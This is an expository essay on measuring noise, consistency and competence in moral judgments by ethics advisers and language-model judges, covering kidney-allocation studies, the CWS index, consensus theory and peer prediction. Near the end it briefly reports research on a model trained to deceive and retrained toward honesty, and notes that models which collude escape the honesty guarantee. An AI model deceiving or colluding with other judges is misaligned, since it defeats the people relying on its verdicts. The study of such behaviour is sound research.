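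Nesterak's *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About 'Noise'* describes an audit of an insurance company in which underwriters set prices for the same customers. Executives expected the prices to vary by about 10 per cent, but they varied by around 55 per cent.

### The same person on another day

None of these audits had anyone decide the same case twice, so they could not isolate occasion noise, which can be large in other kinds of work. Kahneman and colleagues report that software developers who estimated the completion time for the same task on two separate days gave estimates that differed by 71 per cent on average.

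Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, tested whether moral choices vary in this way. They asked people recruited online which of two patients should receive the only available kidney. Participants answered 60 such questions in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six of the questions appeared in every session, with the order of the patients or their details changed to make the repeats harder to recognise. The researchers analysed answers from 19 people in the first study and 52 in the second.

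Some of the repeated cases were easy. In one, the first patient would gain 20 years of life and the second 10, and most of the other details also favoured the first. Participants chose the first patient 99.7 per cent of the time. In a harder case, the first patient would gain 10 years, had waited five years for a kidney and had an elderly dependent. The second would gain 20 years, had waited three years and had no dependents. Participants chose the first patient 52.9 per cent of the time.

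Boerstler and colleagues measured stability as the share of sessions in which a person chose the patient they picked more often in that case, so the lowest possible score is 50 per cent. Someone who chose the same patient in eight sessions out of ten would be 80 per cent stable. In the easy cases, average stability was at least 99 per cent. In the four cases that divided participants most, it was between 86 and 90 per cent, so 10 to 14 per cent of answers went against the person's own usual choice. The paper's summary gives a wider range for instability in controversial cases, 10 to 18 per cent.

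Individuals differed a great deal in how consistent they were. A few people split their answers to a hard case almost evenly, while others never changed theirs. Only 5 of the 52 participants in the second study gave the same answer every time to each of the six repeated cases.

Carelessness does not seem to explain the changes, because people in the second study took longer over answers that went against their usual choice. In the hard case described above, these answers took 13.7 seconds on average, compared with 9.1 seconds for the usual ones. Instability also did not simply increase with the number of details that differed between the patients.

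Changes were more common when the decision was close. The researchers used each person's choices to estimate how much weight he or she gave to each detail, such as years of life gained or time spent waiting. They then added up the weighted details to give each patient a priority score. In the model they used, the probability of choosing patient A depends on the difference d between the scores:

probability of choosing A = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵈ)

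If d is 2, a person chooses A about 88 per cent of the time, but if d is 0.5, only about 62 per cent. A small change in mood or attention can more easily reverse a close decision than a clear one. As expected, answers to hard cases were more stable when the estimated scores were further apart (a correlation of 0.43). The method itself may produce part of this correlation, because the researchers estimated the weights partly from the same repeated answers.

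They also compared how much people agreed with themselves and with others. For each participant in the second study, they trained a statistical model on the answers from each session and used the models to predict choices between millions of pairs of patients. Models of the same person agreed on 79.6 per cent of pairs on average, while models of different people agreed on 73.4 per cent. People seemed to agree with themselves only slightly more than with other participants.

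This comparison probably makes people look less consistent than they were. Each session provided only about 60 answers for training a model, so even models trained on a simulated person who followed fixed rules agreed on only 88.6 per cent of pairs. The models used to compare different people were trained on all of each person's sessions, which should have made them more accurate.

Paul Rehren and Walter Sinnott-Armstrong found similar instability in 2023 using dilemmas about sacrificing some people to save others. Boerstler and colleagues report that 8 to 20 per cent of participants in that study reversed their verdict on whether someone should make the sacrifice. These figures count people, whereas the kidney figures count answers, so the two ranges are not directly comparable.

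Ethics consultants may be steadier than people who spend ten seconds on an imaginary patient. They have more time, more information and colleagues to consult. They would also be more likely to remember a case, so an auditor would have to disguise it and wait before presenting it again. (Testing a language model is easier, since a developer can put the same question to it many times in separate conversations.)

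### Whether moral disagreement is noise

Noise is *unwanted* variation, so the scatter an audit finds is noise only if people ought to have agreed. Sibony gives the example of two doctors who diagnose the same patient differently, at least one of whom must be wrong. Kahneman's example of welcome variation is film reviewing, since nobody wants all reviewers to have the same opinion. Ethics advisers may have more in common with the reviewers. If one gives priority to a patient's earlier remarks and another to his daughter's wishes, they may be aiming at different targets rather than missing the same one.

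The sentencing studies give this objection some support. Clancy and colleagues asked judges the purpose of some of their sentences, and in most cases no single purpose had a majority. In about half the cases, judges who wanted to keep the offender from committing more crimes gave longer prison terms than those who hoped to rehabilitate him. Judges' political outlook, region and opinions about punishment, along with a few other factors, explained about 40 per cent of the variation in their average prison terms. The judges named their purposes only after choosing the sentences, so some may have been rationalising. Even so, Clancy and colleagues conclude that judges seem to follow "self-made guidelines". Partridge and Eldridge likewise thought that each judge in their study might have a rational and consistent explanation for his sentences, although the explanations would have to differ between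 judges.

One reply is that the scatter is unfair. Even if 3 years and 20 years are both defensible sentences for the same crime, the offender who gets 20 has reason to complain that his sentence depended on which judge was available. A family could make the same complaint about the adviser on duty. Defenders of discretion answer that judges must be free to respond to the details of each case. TRAC's *Equal Justice and Sentencing Practices Among Federal District Court Judges*, a report on US court data, warns that differences between judges are not necessarily unwarranted. But the details of the case can't explain the scatter in a noise audit, because everyone in the audit is given the same ones.

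Fairness is a reason for advisers to give the same answer, but it does not determine which answer they should give. A hospital could remove all scatter by ordering its advisers to follow the closest relative in every case, but patients whose relatives ignored their wishes would be worse off. Sentencing guidelines raise the same problem. Clancy and colleagues describe them as replacing an order created by each judge with one created by a commission. A 1984 US law led to mandatory guidelines for federal judges, which became advisory in 2005. According to Kahneman, noise then returned roughly to its previous level, and judges were happier.

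When advisers disagree because of their values, a hospital might do better to tell the family about the disagreement than to force the advisers to agree. Turner, quoted in Kusterbeck's article, says that conflicting recommendations need not be an ethical concern if consultants are open about why they disagree. The family could then hear the case for each option, not just the one the adviser on duty prefers.

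The objection is weakest against occasion noise. If on Monday an adviser recommends withdrawing treatment, and on Thursday she recommends continuing it given the same facts, differences in values between people cannot explain the change. If there is one right answer, she was wrong on one of the two days. If the right answer depends on her own values, and they favour one option, one of her recommendations went against them. If both options are acceptable, she may not have been wrong on either day, but something other than the facts or her values may have decided which recommendation the family heard.

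A change of answer can still have a good explanation. She may have thought of a new argument on Wednesday and changed her mind permanently. The stability score in the kidney study doesn't distinguish this from wavering, since someone who chose one patient in the first five sessions and the other in the last five would score 50 per cent, just like someone who alternated. An auditor can tell these patterns apart by looking at the order of the answers and asking for reasons.

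She may also think the options are equally good. Boerstler and colleagues point out that a person who is indifferent between two patients could choose either on different days while following the same principles. Their participants had to pick one patient, so the study could not show how many would have called the choice a tie. An audit could offer "both are acceptable" as an answer. The researchers also note that even when the person choosing is indifferent, the patients still care who gets the kidney. A hospital can settle a true tie openly, for example by drawing lots, instead of leaving it to an adviser's mood.

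A hospital can show that a reversal without such an explanation is a fault, even if it does not know the right answer. It can then ask the adviser to reconsider the case or discuss it with a colleague, but the reversal does not show which recommendation to keep.

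## Scoring one judge by consistency and discrimination

An adviser who never reverses a recommendation may be consistent only because she recommends the same thing for everyone. If she rates every case 5 out of 10, an auditor who shows her the cases again will find no occasion noise. Her ratings also need to show discrimination, meaning they differ when the cases differ. In 2003 David Weiss and James Shanteau combined consistency and discrimination in a ratio called the Cochran-Weiss-Shanteau (CWS) index, which scores a single judge without an answer key. William Cochran, a statistician, had suggested a similar ratio for comparing scales of measurement.

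Weiss and Shanteau treat the judge as a measuring instrument. A good kitchen scale gives different readings for an apple and a melon, and the same reading whenever someone reweighs the apple. *Who's the Best?* (2014) lists three properties of such an instrument: discrimination, consistency and validity. An assessor can observe the first two directly, but checking validity requires ground truth, so the index leaves it out.

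### Calculating the index

The index is a ratio:

CWS = discrimination / inconsistency

According to Weiss, Brennan and colleagues (2009), in *Criteria for performance evaluation*, any suitable measures of the two properties will do. For numerical ratings, researchers have used mean squares, which come from the analysis of variance. If a judge rates k cases n times each, the formulas are:

discrimination = n × (sum of squared differences between each case's average and the overall average) / (k − 1)

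inconsistency = (sum of squared differences between each rating and its case's average) / (k × (n − 1))

Suppose judges D and E each rate three cases twice, some weeks apart. As in the worked audit, they rate from 0 to 10 how strongly they favour continuing treatment.

| Judge | Case 1 | Case 2 | Case 3 | Discrimination | Inconsistency | CWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 2, 3 | 5, 5 | 8, 7 | 12.5 | 0.33 | 37.5 |
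| E | 2, 6 | 5, 3 | 8, 6 | 6 | 4 | 1.5 |

D's averages for the three cases are 2.5, 5 and 7.5, and the overall average is 5. Discrimination is therefore 2 × (6.25 + 0 + 6.25) / 2 = 12.5. Four of D's ratings differ from their case's average by 0.5 and the other two equal it, so inconsistency is (4 × 0.25) / 3 = 0.33. E's averages are 4, 4 and 7, which gives a discrimination of 2 × (1 + 1 + 4) / 2 = 6 and an inconsistency of (8 + 2 + 2) / 3 = 4.

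Both judges gave 2, 5 and 8 the first time, so a hospital that had asked them only once could not have told them apart. Someone who picked numbers at random would tend to score around 1, because random ratings vary as much within cases as between them. With so few cases, and assuming random ratings follow a bell curve, a random rater would score at least as high as E (1.5) about a third of the time and at least as high as D (37.5) less than 1% of the time.

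### The judge who uses the wrong feature

Judge F rates patients by their income. The richer the patient, the more strongly F favours continuing treatment.

| Case | Evidence of the patient's wishes | Income | D's ratings | F's ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Refused a ventilator several times | High | 2, 3 | 8, 7 |
| 2 | Unclear | Low | 5, 5 | 2, 3 |
| 3 | Asked for every useful treatment | Middle | 8, 7 | 5, 5 |

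F gave D's ratings to different cases, so F also scores 37.5. The calculation uses only the ratings and which of them belong to the same case, so it cannot show which features of the patients led to a rating. A judge who subtracted each of D's ratings from 10, and so favoured withdrawal wherever D favoured continuing, would also score 37.5. A judge who rated every case two points lower than D would too, so the index cannot reveal bias either.

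Weiss and colleagues acknowledge that an expert who consistently responds to an irrelevant feature can get a high score. They call the index "necessary but not sufficient" because people who do a task well will score highly, but so may people who don't. Their remedy is to choose carefully what to measure, which takes knowledge of the field. Researchers who studied air traffic controllers, for example, eventually settled on how long planes took to cross a controller's sector.

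In hospital ethics, deciding which features should affect a rating is part of the moral question. Nearly everyone would agree that F should ignore the patient's income, and an assessor who suspected F of using it could change only the income and check whether F's rating changed (an invariance test). But people disagree about whether a judge should follow the daughter's wishes or the friend's report of what the patient said, and a judge who did either could score 37.5.

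### Tests on tasks with known answers

Researchers have used this approach in livestock judging, auditing, hiring, medical assessment and the oil and gas industry, among other fields (Lee et al., 2012). However, they need tasks with checkable answers to test whether the index tracks skill.

Weiss and colleagues tested the index on mental arithmetic and golf. Twenty students added and multiplied pairs of numbers in their heads under time pressure, and saw every problem twice. Twelve experienced golfers putted towards a target from nine places. The researchers ranked the participants by accuracy and by the index, which they calculated without using the correct answers or the position of the target. A rank correlation is 1 if two rankings are identical and 0 if they are unrelated. The correlation between accuracy and the index was 0.46 for arithmetic and 0.68 for putting.

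Ranking people by how close they came to the group's average answer worked better, with correlations of 0.70 and 0.89. Weiss and colleagues warn that people may agree on poor answers, and recommend consensus as a substitute only for tasks that people do reasonably well. They also tested whether each student's answers followed the general pattern of addition or multiplication. Following the pattern had almost no correlation with accuracy, because most students' answers fitted it, including those of students who were often far off.

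Realistic simulations of air traffic control are closer to professional work. In these, controllers with higher scores made fewer separation errors, in which planes come too close to each other. In another simulation, Weiss and Shanteau (2007) found that the index detected improvement with practice better than an error count did, because experts make too few errors for a count to distinguish them. The index might have the same advantage for a hospital assessing its ethics advisers, since competent advisers rarely make mistakes that everyone would recognise.

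In *Measuring expertise in weather-related aeronautical risk perception* (Pauley, O'Hare and Wiggins, 2009), qualified pilots, student pilots and geography students rated how risky it would be to fly in various weather conditions. Scores on the index did not differ significantly between the three groups and were unrelated to flight experience. The qualified pilots discriminated most between the scenarios, but the geography students were the most consistent. Because the index divides discrimination by inconsistency, the pilots' greater discrimination did not give them a clearly higher score.

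Pauley and colleagues then added a task designed to make participants rely less on memory, and this time more experienced pilots scored higher. The second study included only qualified pilots, so it does not show that the new procedure can separate pilots from geography students. It also used experience as the standard of skill. That may be reasonable for pilots, who find out what the weather was like, but years of practice are poor evidence of good moral judgment.

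The arithmetic and golf results are the most direct evidence for the index, because the researchers could measure each participant's error. But all the students were trying to find the same sum, and all the golfers were aiming at the same mark. A student whose answers changed with the numbers was probably using the right feature of the problem, whereas an ethics adviser whose ratings change from patient to patient may be responding to any of many features, including some that should not affect the rating.

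### Why moral cases distort the score

A judge can score badly because the cases are alike. Suppose D rates three other patients, all of whom deserve about a 5, and gives (5, 6), (5, 5) and (5, 4). Inconsistency is still 0.33, but discrimination falls to 0.5, so D now scores 1.5, the same as E, even though D has not become a worse judge. A high score is therefore necessary for good judgment only if the cases deserve different ratings, and in hard moral cases nobody can be sure that they do.

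The arithmetic study may contain an example of this. One of the best students scored 16.8 on sums of two-digit numbers and 22.6 on sums of three-digit numbers, although the student's average error rose from 0.06 to 0.40. The larger numbers were further apart, which would raise discrimination. Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, demonstrates the problem with a different reliability ratio, which describes how consistently the items on a checklist rank a set of answers. When Zhu's simulations kept the grader's error rate at 4.72 per cent and changed only how much the answers differed in quality, the ratio ranged from 0.01 to 0.68.

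A hospital can therefore compare two advisers' scores only if both rated the same cases. To make sure that some cases differ, it could include a competent patient who has refused a ventilator in writing and another who wants a treatment that will probably work. An adviser who rates these two alike has made a mistake. But these are easy cases, so getting them right would be little evidence of how she handles the harder ventilator case.

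Repetition causes more trouble, because an adviser who has spent an hour on a dying man and his daughter will recognise them when they come back. If she remembers giving the case a 3, she may give it a 3 again without thinking, in which case her consistency partly reflects her memory. *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) repeated the kidney study with more participants and disguised the repeated cases in much the same way. The 404 people who completed at least three sessions still changed their answers 6 to 20 per cent of the time, depending on the case. Some of this inconsistency may come from the disguise, since order can affect judgments.

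An adviser can also lose points by changing her mind for a good reason. Suppose she rates the three cases 2, 5 and 8, then reads a persuasive argument that doctors give up too early on unconscious patients. The next month she rates the cases 4, 7 and 10. Her discrimination is 18 and her inconsistency is 2, so she scores 9. If she had ignored the argument and repeated her first ratings, her inconsistency would have been zero and her score would have had no upper limit.

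People do change their minds in this way. In *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), two participants interviewed about who should receive a kidney changed their opinion on whether a patient's dependents matter when the interviewer asked for their reasons. Keswani and colleagues found that some participants gradually relied on fewer details. These people may have been getting tired or working out what they cared about, and their choices alone could not show which.

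The ratio also favours advisers who follow simple rules. An adviser who gives a 10 whenever the closest relative wants treatment and a 0 whenever the relative does not will be perfectly consistent and use both ends of the scale. One who also weighs the prognosis and the friend's credibility will probably be less consistent when the decision is close. In the larger kidney study, people who took more details into account gave less stable answers. A hospital that promoted its highest scorers could therefore end up promoting the advisers who consider the fewest details.

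For these reasons, reporting discrimination and inconsistency separately is safer than ranking advisers by the ratio. E's change from 2 to 6 on the first case is worth asking about, whatever E's overall score.

### Running a language model afresh

Some of these difficulties disappear when the judge is a language model. A model that starts each conversation afresh has no record of its previous rating, so testers can repeat a case without waiting weeks or disguising it. Using the same version of the model each time also rules out learning between runs. A different rating therefore doesn't reflect a lasting change in the model, although one run may have included an argument that another lacked.

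Developers can also collect far more ratings from a model than from any person. In *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, Huang (2026) sent ten models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google more than 1.35 million separate requests on twenty moral dilemmas. Part of the study used rating scales to place each model's view of each dilemma between −1 and 1. Every model's views covered the full range, and equivalent ways of asking typically moved them by only 0.10 to 0.21. By these standards the models discriminated and were fairly consistent, but Huang did not set out to judge whether their views were right.

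Other studies have found that consistency depends on the model and the question. *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026) repeatedly put healthcare cases to 19 model configurations. Depending on the question, the typical model gave its most common rating in 63 to 84 per cent of trials. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 rarely changed their answers when a scenario was repeated. In all four models tested, the more the answers to a scenario varied on repetition, the more often changes to that scenario reversed the verdict. Repeating a question can therefore be a simple way to find cases that need closer examination.

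A model can also be consistent without discriminating much. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) scored models' explanations on the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's scale of moral development, which runs from avoiding punishment to following universal principles. Each model's scores were nearly the same across six dilemmas. Such uniform scores would give a model a low discrimination score, but this is not clearly a fault, because the same kind of principle might properly apply to all six.

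Fresh runs do not help with judge F's error, since a model that responds to income can do so every time. They also let developers raise the index by lowering the model's temperature, a setting that controls how much randomness goes into its choice of words. At a very low temperature, the model gives almost the same answer every time, so inconsistency approaches zero and the index can become very large, although the model's moral judgment is no better. Zhu points out that repeated runs with one wording measure only this kind of randomness. To learn whether a verdict depends on how the question is phrased, the developer has to vary the phrasing.

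Training can also make a model more consistent without improving its judgment. In *Consistency Is Not Validity*, De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) trained a small Google model on its own preferences between competing arguments it had written about dilemmas from classic novels. Reversing the order of the options changed its verdict in 14.3 per cent of ambiguous scenarios before training and 6.6 per cent afterwards. But when the same dispute was told from each side, the model still sided with the narrator both times about as often as before (44.0 per cent, against 45.3 before training). Its accuracy at picking the moral of a fable from five options, a task with agreed answers, fell from 56.5 to 53.4 per cent.

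De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues improved consistency even more by adding four worked examples to the untrained model's instructions. Reversing the options then changed only 2.1 per cent of its verdicts on the ambiguous scenarios. However, the model also called 32 of the 587 scenarios with a widely agreed answer impossible to resolve, up from 5.

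## Estimating competence from agreement between judges

The CWS index scores each judge separately. When several judges decide the same cases, an assessor can also compare their answers and, under certain assumptions, estimate from their agreement alone how often each judge is right. In an exam, for example, students who know an answer all write the same thing, while guesses vary, so the students who agree most with the others probably know the most.

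Romney, Weller and Batchelder turned this idea into a mathematical method, consensus theory, in *Culture as Consensus* (1986). They had in mind anthropologists, who often ask people about local plants or illnesses without knowing the correct answers or who is best informed.

### Three judges, three unknowns

In consensus theory, a judge's competence is the probability that she knows the answer to a question. If she doesn't know, she guesses. On yes-or-no questions, a judge with a competence of 0.9 is right 95 per cent of the time, because she knows the answer 90 per cent of the time and guesses correctly half of the remaining time.

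Two judges can give the same answer because both know it, because one knows it and the other guesses it, or because both make the same guess. If their competences are D₁ and D₂ and each question has L possible answers, these possibilities add up to:

probability of agreement = D₁D₂ + (1 − D₁D₂) / L

Rearranging the formula removes the agreement due to guessing:

corrected agreement = (L × observed agreement − 1) / (L − 1) = D₁D₂

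Chance-corrected agreement between two judges therefore equals the product of their competences. Suppose advisers G, H and J answer a long list of yes-or-no questions. G and H agree on 86 per cent of them, G and J on 81.5 per cent, and H and J on 78 per cent. The corrected figures are 0.72, 0.63 and 0.56, which gives three equations:

G × H = 0.72

G × J = 0.63

H × J = 0.56

Multiplying the first two and dividing by the third gives G² = 0.72 × 0.63 / 0.56 = 0.81, so G's competence is 0.9. H's competence is then 0.72 / 0.9 = 0.8, and J's is 0.63 / 0.9 = 0.7. Two judges would not be enough, because they give only one equation for two unknowns. With more than three judges, a computer finds the competences that best fit all the pairs.

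The assessor can then estimate the answers by giving more competent judges more weight. For yes-or-no questions, the weight is the natural logarithm of (1 + D) / (1 − D), which is 2.94 for G, 2.20 for H and 1.73 for J. If G says yes and the other two say no, "no" has the greater total weight, 3.93 to 2.94. If both answers were equally likely beforehand, the probability that "no" is correct is 73 per cent.

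The equations also have a second solution, in which the competences are −0.9, −0.8 and −0.7. These judges would be wrong 95, 90 and 85 per cent of the time but would agree exactly as often as before, so we cannot tell from agreement alone whether a panel is nearly always right or nearly always wrong. Consensus theory rules out the second solution by assuming that nobody does worse than guessing.

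### Tests with known answers

Romney and colleagues tried the method on 41 students who answered 40 true-or-false questions of general knowledge. Competences estimated from agreement correlated at 0.93 with those calculated from the students' real scores. The method also recovered the right answer to every question except one, the false statement that an actor called Burton had played Spartacus, which most students believed.

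With only four of the students, two strong and two weak, the method still got 37 of the 40 answers right.

Weller and Mann (1997), in *Assessing Rater Performance without a "Gold Standard" Using Consensus Theory*, used the theory to estimate both the correct diagnoses for a set of elbow radiographs and the competence of the people reading them. They then compared the estimates with follow-up data on the patients. They also applied the theory to 1,200 simulated data sets. When the raters were highly competent, the estimates of competence and diagnosis were accurate, even if raters leaned towards one diagnosis.

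No follow-up data could settle the ventilator case, and a hospital would want to find out whether the raters, its ethics advisers, are highly competent in the first place.

### Allowing for different kinds of error

Consensus theory gives each judge a single number, but judges can err in different ways. One doctor may miss many fractures and never report one that isn't there, while another reports fractures everywhere. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, introduced a method that estimates a separate rate for each kind of error. It works by repetition:

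1. Make a first guess at the answer to each case, usually the majority's.
2. Treat these guesses as correct and draw up a table of errors for each judge, showing how often she gives each answer when each answer is right.
3. Use the tables to work out how probable each answer is in each case.
4. Draw up new tables, counting each case in proportion to those probabilities, and repeat until the figures stop changing.

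Suppose an ethics adviser's table shows that she recommends withdrawal in 60 per cent of the cases where it is right and 5 per cent of those where continuing is right. Her recommendation to withdraw then multiplies the odds that withdrawal is right by 0.60 / 0.05 = 12. Her recommendation to continue multiplies the odds that continuing is right by only 0.95 / 0.40 = 2.4, because she also recommends continuing in 40 per cent of the cases where withdrawal is right. A simple vote would count both recommendations equally.

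The method also can't distinguish a panel of judges from one in which the labels are swapped and each judge is wrong as often as the original was right. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026), which applies the method to AI judges, chooses whichever version agrees better with majority votes. The result therefore still depends on majority votes, which the method was meant to improve on.

### Choosing the judge who resembles the others

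A related but simpler method needs no model of guessing. In *How to detect high-performing individuals and groups*, Kurvers, Herzog and colleagues (2019) calculated each person's average rate of agreement with the others on yes-or-no decisions and compared it with accuracy.

| Task | People | Cases | Correlation between similarity and accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer diagnosis | 101 radiologists | 155 | 0.56 |
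| Skin cancer diagnosis | 40 dermatologists | 108 | 0.83 |
| Political forecasts | 90 forecasters | 94 | 0.84 |
| Which of two cities is larger | 99 people | 1,000 | 0.84 |

About 20 to 30 decisions were enough to identify people who then did better than average on new cases. The accurate judges resembled one another, while the inaccurate ones made mistakes in many different ways.

The result follows from arithmetic if errors are independent. If a colleague is right 80 per cent of the time, a judge who is right 90 per cent of the time will agree with him in 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74 per cent of cases, and one who is right 60 per cent of the time will agree with him in 56 per cent. But if the colleague is right only 40 per cent of the time, the better judge agrees with him less often than the worse one (42 per cent against 48). Kurvers and colleagues therefore require that people be right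 more than half the time on average. They think this is reasonable for most yes-or-no problems, and it probably is for tumours and cities.

Even in their data, judges whose decisions were more similar to other people's were more likely to be correct only on cases where the majority was right.

### Answers that are more popular than expected

Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, found a way to overrule a mistaken majority. They asked people whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, and how they thought others would answer. Most said yes, because Philadelphia is a large and famous city, but the capital is Harrisburg. People who said yes expected nearly everyone to agree, while those who said no expected to be outnumbered, presumably because they knew about Harrisburg and realised that others didn't. As a result, "no" received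 more votes than people had predicted on average, and the method picks this "surprisingly popular" answer.

The reasoning depends on people knowing roughly how others would vote if each answer were true. Suppose 90 per cent would say yes if Philadelphia were the capital, and 60 per cent would if it were not. People who are unsure will predict a yes vote between 60 and 90 per cent. If the actual share is 60 per cent, fewer people said yes than predicted, so "no" must be right.

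Across 490 questions about state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and art prices, the method made 21.3 per cent fewer errors than a majority vote. The reduction was 48 per cent for state capitals and 14 per cent for general knowledge. It helped with art because people reasonably assume that most paintings are cheap. A typical art professional had a 30 per cent chance of placing a $100,000 work above $30,000, but a majority of professionals did so only 10 per cent of the time.

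Giving more weight to confident people is a more obvious but less dependable remedy. *When Are Two Heads Better than One and Why?* (Koriat, 2012) found that people are more confident in common answers, whether or not those answers are correct. When most participants were wrong, relying on the more confident member of a pair gave worse decisions than relying on the better member.

Prelec and colleagues tested their method only on questions with known answers, so their results don't show whether it works on moral questions. They suggest that it can also handle questions nobody can verify, including legal and historical disputes, but warn that it can fail if the evidence available to people is incomplete or misleading.

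### How a shared prejudice defeats the method

Consensus theory assumes that one answer key applies to every judge, and that for any given right answer, judges err independently of one another. (It also assumes that all questions are equally difficult, but Romney and colleagues found in simulations that violating this assumption matters little.) The Dawid-Skene method relies on the same two assumptions. The second fails if most judges share a prejudice.

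Suppose five ethics advisers each consider 20 patients. Ten patients have refused a ventilator in writing. The other ten have asked for treatment that will probably work, and eight of them have a lifelong disability. Four of the advisers believe that a disabled person's life is not worth prolonging. The cases are easy so that the right answers are clear.

| Patients | Number | Right recommendation | Four advisers | Fifth adviser |
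|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refused a ventilator | 10 | Withdraw | Withdraw | Withdraw |
| Want treatment, not disabled | 2 | Continue | Continue | Continue |
| Want treatment, disabled | 8 | Continue | Withdraw | Continue |

The four advisers agree with one another in all 20 cases and with the fifth in 12. Corrected for chance, agreement is 1 among the four and 2 × 0.6 − 1 = 0.2 between each of them and the fifth. The only competences that fit these values are 1 for each of the four and 0.2 for the fifth.

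| Adviser | Cases right | True competence | Estimated competence | Average agreement with the others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each of the four | 60% | 0.2 | 1.0 | 90% |
| The fifth | 100% | 1.0 | 0.2 | 60% |

The method has exactly reversed the true figures. The assessor could not detect this from the answers, because the model fits them perfectly. The Dawid-Skene method would treat the four advisers' answers as correct and the fifth adviser as wrongly continuing treatment in 8 of 18 cases. Choosing the most typical adviser would also fail, even though the five are right 68 per cent of the time on average, well above the required half. Kurvers and colleagues acknowledge that their result may not hold when the correlation between errors differs across groups of people or cases.

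The surprisingly popular method might select the fifth adviser's answer. Suppose that, for each disabled patient, the four predict that 95 per cent of advisers will recommend withdrawal, while the fifth, who knows her colleagues, predicts 80 per cent. The average prediction is 92 per cent, but only 80 per cent recommend it. Continuing is therefore more popular than predicted, so the method selects it.

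However, the method would choose a bigot's answer over the majority's in the same way. On a panel of five, four advisers might ignore patients' income while the fifth would withdraw treatment from the poor. If the four can't imagine a colleague thinking this, and the fifth knows that the others disagree, the votes and predictions will be the same as before, and the method will recommend withdrawing treatment from poor patients. Knowing that you are in the minority on the Philadelphia question suggests that you know a fact others have missed, but on a moral question it may only mean that you hold an unusual view and are aware of it.

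Everyone can see which adviser is right in these examples because the cases are easy. In a hard case, an adviser with a low score may have noticed something her colleagues missed, or she may be confused. The same was true of consultant C, who dissented in the noise audit.

### Advisers with different values

Value pluralism undermines the other assumption, that there is a single answer key. Suppose eight of ten advisers always follow the patient's reported wishes and two always follow the closest relative. If both approaches are defensible, neither group is making errors. But if the relative disagrees with the patient's wishes in 40 per cent of cases, consensus theory will give the eight a competence of almost 1 and the two about 0.25. A hospital that dismissed the two as incompetent would be penalising them for being in the minority.

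Consensus theory includes a check that can sometimes detect this. If everyone shares an answer key, one underlying pattern should explain most of the agreement between them. Romney and colleagues studied how people in a Guatemalan town classified 27 diseases. When people judged whether each disease was contagious, the first pattern explained 69 per cent of the variation and the second 8 per cent. When they judged whether it needed "hot" or "cold" medicine, the figures were 23 and 20 per cent. Romney and colleagues concluded that people did not share a set of beliefs about hot and cold medicine, although many earlier writers had assumed they did.

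Assessors commonly require the first pattern to be at least three times as strong as the second. If ten advisers split seven to three, the ratio would be about 2.6 and the panel would fail, alerting the assessor to a problem. With the eight-to-two split, the ratio would be 4.3 and the panel would pass. The check therefore works best when the groups are similar in size, and it may miss the small minorities whom the method treats worst. Passing shows that a panel largely agrees, but the four prejudiced advisers also largely agreed.

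### Language models that share mistakes

Developers often use several language models to judge other models' answers and trust a verdict more if the judges agree. This is only reasonable if the judges make different mistakes. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) lists reasons to doubt that they do, including overlapping training text, similar designs and reused instructions.

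Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured the problem with nine models from seven families. The main task was to say whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. If k judges' errors have an average correlation of r, a standard formula gives the number of independent judges who would provide as much information:

effective number of judges = k / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

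The correlation was 0.391, so the nine judges were equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 questions, whereas independent judges would almost never all be wrong together. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9 per cent of the time, compared with the 99.99 per cent that independence would imply. Across four data sets, the Dawid-Skene method and another weighting method closed at most 11 per cent of the gap between the panel's accuracy and that of independent judges.

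More capable models are not necessarily more independent. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on choosing the better of two answers. Each was right 91 to 93 per cent of the time, but their errors correlated at 0.56, and they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Although three different companies built them, the three models were equivalent to only 1.4 independent judges.

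Both studies could measure shared errors only because they had reference answers to compare the models with. Kohli's reference answers were themselves a consensus, the majority views of 100 people. Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted examples to find out which mistakes judges share. For moral questions, the only widely trusted examples are easy cases, and models that share no mistakes on those may still share a bias on hard ones.

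### Rewarding honest answers

Another group of methods, called peer prediction, rewards people for answers that help to predict what others say. Economists designed them to encourage honesty where nobody can check the answers. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, adapted one to language models. One model's answer serves as a clue and another's as the target. A third model, which may be small and weak, estimates the probability of the target answer before and after seeing the clue:

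score = log(probability after the clue) − log(probability before the clue)

If the probability rises from 20 to 60 per cent, the first model scores log 3, or about 1.1. The models take turns in each role. An informed answer usually helps predict a less informed one, because someone who can solve a difficult problem can often guess where others will go wrong.

Qiu and colleagues took a model they had trained to deceive and retrained it on pairs of high- and low-scoring answers. It regained most of its lost accuracy, even though the model estimating the probabilities was about sixty times smaller. The 37,079 questions came from 85 fields, including philosophy and law, but all had answers the researchers could check.

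Honest answers are mathematically guaranteed to be a stable strategy if everyone shares the same background expectations, or if the pool of models is large and varied enough. The guarantee doesn't cover models that collude. It also doesn't stop prejudiced advisers from outscoring others, because it concerns only honesty, and the four prejudiced advisers were honest. If the predictor knew nothing about the patients except how often the advisers' answers occurred together, each of the four would score 0.26 on average and the fifth 0.07.

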